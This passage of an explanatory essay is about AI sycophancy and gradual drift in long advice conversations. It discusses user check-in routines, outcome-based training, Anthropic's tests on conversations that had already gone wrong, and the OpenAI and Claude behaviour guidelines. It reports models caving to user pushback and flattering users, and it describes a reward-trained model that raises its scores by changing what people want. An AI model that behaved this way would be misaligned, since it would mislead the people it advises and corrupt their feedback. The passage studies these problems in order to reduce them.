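Lopez-Lopez and colleagues leave more of the work to the user. They propose simple routines for four moments when people could check their own thinking, and call these moments metacognitive intervention points. Metacognition means monitoring and controlling one's own thinking, such as noticing that one feels sure and deciding to check anyway.

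| Moment | Cue | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| Starting to use the AI | The task could have real consequences | Decides whether the AI is there as a tool, an advisor or a brainstorming partner, and plans to consult an independent source |
| Judging a reply | The person feels very confident, or the reply seems unusually smooth | Asks for the strongest counterargument, or for the same content in a different style |
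| Detecting drift over days or weeks | The person keeps rephrasing the same question, or it is time for a weekly review | Pauses, or asks for alternatives, exceptions and reasons why the current framing might mislead |
| Acting on a conclusion | The person is about to act, especially when the stakes are high | Makes an independent check in proportion to the stakes, and waits a minimum time before a major decision |

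The paper proposes these measures but reports no trial of them. Its research plan includes testing whether such habits last or wear off with repeated use. The paper also suggests related product changes, such as having users draft their own thoughts before the AI responds.

Two of the routines fit the bakery owner's case poorly. She had a new problem each time and never rephrased the same question, so only a weekly review would prompt her to look for drift. If she asked for the strongest argument against the packing bench, she might well hear that it would block the light. In her review, she would also need to ask whether the shop is still doing what she opened it to do.

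Brooks already did much of what the table recommends. He repeatedly asked for evidence, and he consulted a friend, who was impressed. An independent check works only if the other person knows enough to judge. The cues are also easy to miss, because someone who feels certain sees little need to check. Lopez-Lopez and colleagues suggest that people give their AI standing instructions, such as to play devil's advocate, so they don't have to remember to ask each time.

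Such habits have the advantage of not depending on a company's cooperation. Lopez-Lopez and colleagues warn that AI providers' commercial incentives often diverge from the public interest. An assistant that asks awkward questions may lose customers to one that doesn't. When Ibrahim and colleagues had people compare three assistants, slightly more than half wanted to keep the sycophantic one.

### Training on more than the next reply

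Developers could also base rewards on the whole conversation, or on how things turned out later. This would at least let a series of individually good replies count as a failure. Training for accuracy wouldn't be enough, because in simulations by Chandra and colleagues, spirals still occurred when the chatbot was restricted to true facts and when the user was warned.

Developers can measure what happens after people receive advice. Luettgau and colleagues asked people what they had done with a chatbot's advice two to three weeks after receiving it. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) proposes interviewing people after Claude gives them guidance, because transcripts don't show what they did next or whom they would otherwise have asked.

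Using such answers for training is harder. One score for a project with thirty replies doesn't show which replies helped or hurt. If a particular kind of reply raises the final score by 0.1 standard deviations, a developer would need about 1,570 projects with it and as many without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. Comparing single replies is much faster, since a rater can compare two in a minute. Answers about a nine-month project also aren't available until it ends, and by then the company may have replaced the model.

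The person who gives the final score may have changed as well. A model trained only on final satisfaction can score well by making people easier to satisfy. The system in the example by Carroll, Foote and colleagues gains from converting Bob in this way. Developers could record each person's aims at the start and later ask for two ratings, one based on those aims and one based on what the person wants now. The bakery owner might give the kitchen a 3 by the original aims and an 8 by the current ones. Averaging the two would hide the disagreement, and someone at the company would still have to decide how much each should count.

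Developers could also penalise predicted preference shifts, although doing so reduced engagement in the recommender simulation. An assistant's developer would have to predict what a person will want after months of advice on any subject, and what they would have wanted without it. A strict penalty would also discourage teaching. For now, this approach seems better suited to finding suspicious patterns across many users than to deciding what the assistant should tell an individual user.

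### Testing on conversations already going wrong

Most tests of a model start with a new conversation, so they don't show how it responds to a person who has already drifted over a long one. In its guidance study, Anthropic tested models on conversations that had already gone wrong.

A sample of one million Claude conversations from March and April 2026 was reduced to about 639,000 by keeping only unique users. In roughly 38,000 of those, someone asked what they should do in their own life. An automatic grader found sycophancy in 9% of these 38,000 conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations in which the user objected to what it said, and in 9% of the others.

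Anthropic turned the common forms of pushback into artificial relationship scenarios for training. In each one, the model wrote two responses, and another copy of Claude graded them against the company's published principles. To test the resulting models, the researchers used real conversations, shared by users through the feedback button, in which earlier versions of Claude had been sycophantic. They gave part of each conversation to a newer model as if it had written the earlier replies itself, and graded what it wrote next. Models tend to stay consistent with what they have already said, so avoiding sycophancy is harder in this test than in a new conversation.

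Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 on relationship guidance, and it also improved in other areas. In one conversation, a person asked whether their texts were anxious and clingy. An older model changed its answer when the person objected. Opus 4.7 said the texts weren't clingy but pointed out that the person had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation. An assistant would need this ability in order to bring up the bakery owner's neighbours at the right moment.

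The researchers caution that many things change between one model and the next, so they can't say how much the new training contributed. A Claude model did the grading and may share some of the new models' blind spots, and people checked only a small subset of its grades. The researchers also picked conversations in which earlier models had failed, which may favour any newer model with different weaknesses.

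The test covers the assistant's half of the feedback loop. It is a more systematic version of what journalists did when they had other models continue Brooks's conversation. But it still grades one reply at a time. The bakery owner's conversations would not have qualified for it, because none of the replies was sycophantic.

A developer could write test conversations for this kind of case. In each, the user would state an aim at the start and receive nineteen good suggestions that gradually lead away from it. The test would check whether the model mentions the aim before the twentieth. In a matching set, the user would say halfway through that the aim had changed, and the model would fail if it kept bringing up the old one. Without the matching set, a model could pass by repeatedly reminding every user of their original aim.

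### What developers say they want

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published statements relevant to these measures. Claude's constitution (Askell et al., January 2026) asks the model to consider both a person's immediate request and the deeper goals behind it. If someone asks Claude to fix a bug, it should point out other bugs but not necessarily fix them. If someone wants an essay to flow better, Claude shouldn't make substantive changes to the content. The essay example fits the thesis writer's case, and the bug example is close to the helpful reply about the tables.

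Under Claude's constitution, reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, in which case depending on Claude is fine. It's different if they have said they want to improve. Claude may also give emotional support while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support. The constitution lists manipulation, flattery and fostering isolation among the things people often see as corrosive, and describes paternalism and moralising as disrespectful. Claude may voice concerns about a decision within the user's own life, but it should respect the decision.

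The test of reflection is hard to apply to a long series of suggestions. A user can say today whether she wants to learn to code, but the bakery owner could reach different conclusions depending on when and how she reflects.

OpenAI published the current version of its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, on 29 October 2026, ten weeks after the previous version. The changes listed in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* include clearer guidance on false or unsupported premises, which is relevant to cases like Brooks's. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that its models need to understand people's intentions and values in situations that instructions don't cover. One of the new version's five main values is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises as strengthening people's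 ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, a commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), includes the passage closest to the bakery case. According to the Spec, a model that aims for immediate approval fails people where they most need it, but one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" risks paternalism. The model should therefore consider how a user might respond to overlooked consequences or a chance to think, and where appropriate point out those consequences or offer that chance. It shouldn't treat its prediction of what the user would decide as a decision the user has made. The intrusive assistant breaks this rule when it treats an old remark about neighbours as the owner's settled view.

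The Spec's example is an angry email that the user might regret sending. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. That criticism seems fair here, because most people can predict that they'll regret an angry email by morning, whereas the owner may never regret the bench.

These documents describe how models are meant to behave. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI says its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. Most of the Spec's rules are also defaults that users and developers can change. This lets people who don't want check-ins turn them off, but a delivery company that built an assistant for bakeries would have little reason to keep them.

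### Respecting the person's choices

It may seem paternalistic for software to question how an adult runs her shop, though some measures are much more paternalistic than others. A reminder gives her information and leaves every option open, and a suggested pause takes some of her time. Refusing to help with the bench until she has reflected would restrict her, and the case for that is very weak when she is the only person affected. She should also be able to turn the reminders off. Leaving that decision to users means that some of those who turn them off will be the people who most needed them.

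Saved aims may also keep people committed to plans they have outgrown. A dated record puts less pressure on them than a score they have to live up to, especially if they can add to it. In the fourth month, the bakery owner could add that she now wants to earn enough to take Sundays off. The assistant should keep both entries, because deleting the first would bring back the moving baseline. As Ashton and Franklin suggest, it can also ask what she would hate to lose, so that the record allows for what she learns. In Lang's co-reasoning, users are asked to give reasons when they disown a value, but for a bakery it seems enough to show the owner both entries and accept her answer.

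People will dismiss reminders if too many are mistaken. In Anthropic's study of a week of conversations, the rarest cases were the 0.076% with severe potential to distort someone's beliefs. If a detector caught nine in ten of these and wrongly flagged one in a hundred of the rest, it would give 68 correct warnings and 999 mistaken ones in 100,000 conversations. Only about one warning in sixteen would be right, and most users would reasonably learn to ignore them. Drift in a long project may be more common than these cases, but nobody has a good estimate. A mistaken reminder also does less harm as part of a useful answer, as in the helpful exchange, than as an alert that interrupts the user.

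### Who keeps the record and who writes the summary

A record of someone's aims is personal. The owner's record might mention that she was lonely or is afraid of ending up like her father. Such a record is both useful and risky because it carries over from one conversation to the next. Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, reports that OpenAI's new Model Spec has a section on how models should use memories and earlier conversations. Loupia (2026), in *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions plutôt que de suivre vos*, describes the example of a user who has told ChatGPT about her pregnancy. When she later asks for a message to colleagues about changing restaurants, ChatGPT should leave the pregnancy out.

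By the same rule, the assistant shouldn't mention the owner's loneliness when it drafts a job advertisement for a packer. It could keep her aims in a bakery project file that she can read, correct and delete. She could instead keep them in a notebook and paste them in when she wants a review, which is more private, but she has to remember to do it.

Stored notes can also make the assistant more agreeable. Jain and colleagues found that a short user profile had this effect on three of the five models they tested. Those profiles were general, and a sentence about what a shop is for might have less effect. Developers who add such notes should measure sycophancy with and without them.

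Finally, an assistant that sums up a person's path can influence how she judges it. In the ninth month, "You've given up most of what you opened the shop for" and "You've built a trade that pays the rent" could both be accurate. The owner may not notice a mistake in the summary, since most people in the choice-blindness survey accepted at least one reversed answer as their own. If the assistant that proposed the thirty steps also writes the summary, it may repeat the slant of the conversation.

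Quoting the owner's exact words, with dates, leaves less room for this than paraphrasing, although someone still has to pick the quotations. The order of the review can also help, since the people in the experiment by Petitmengin and colleagues noticed far more swaps after recalling their choices in detail. Before showing the owner a summary, the assistant could ask her to write a few lines about what she wanted when she opened and why she took out the tables. She can then compare her account with the saved messages and ask about anything that doesn't match.
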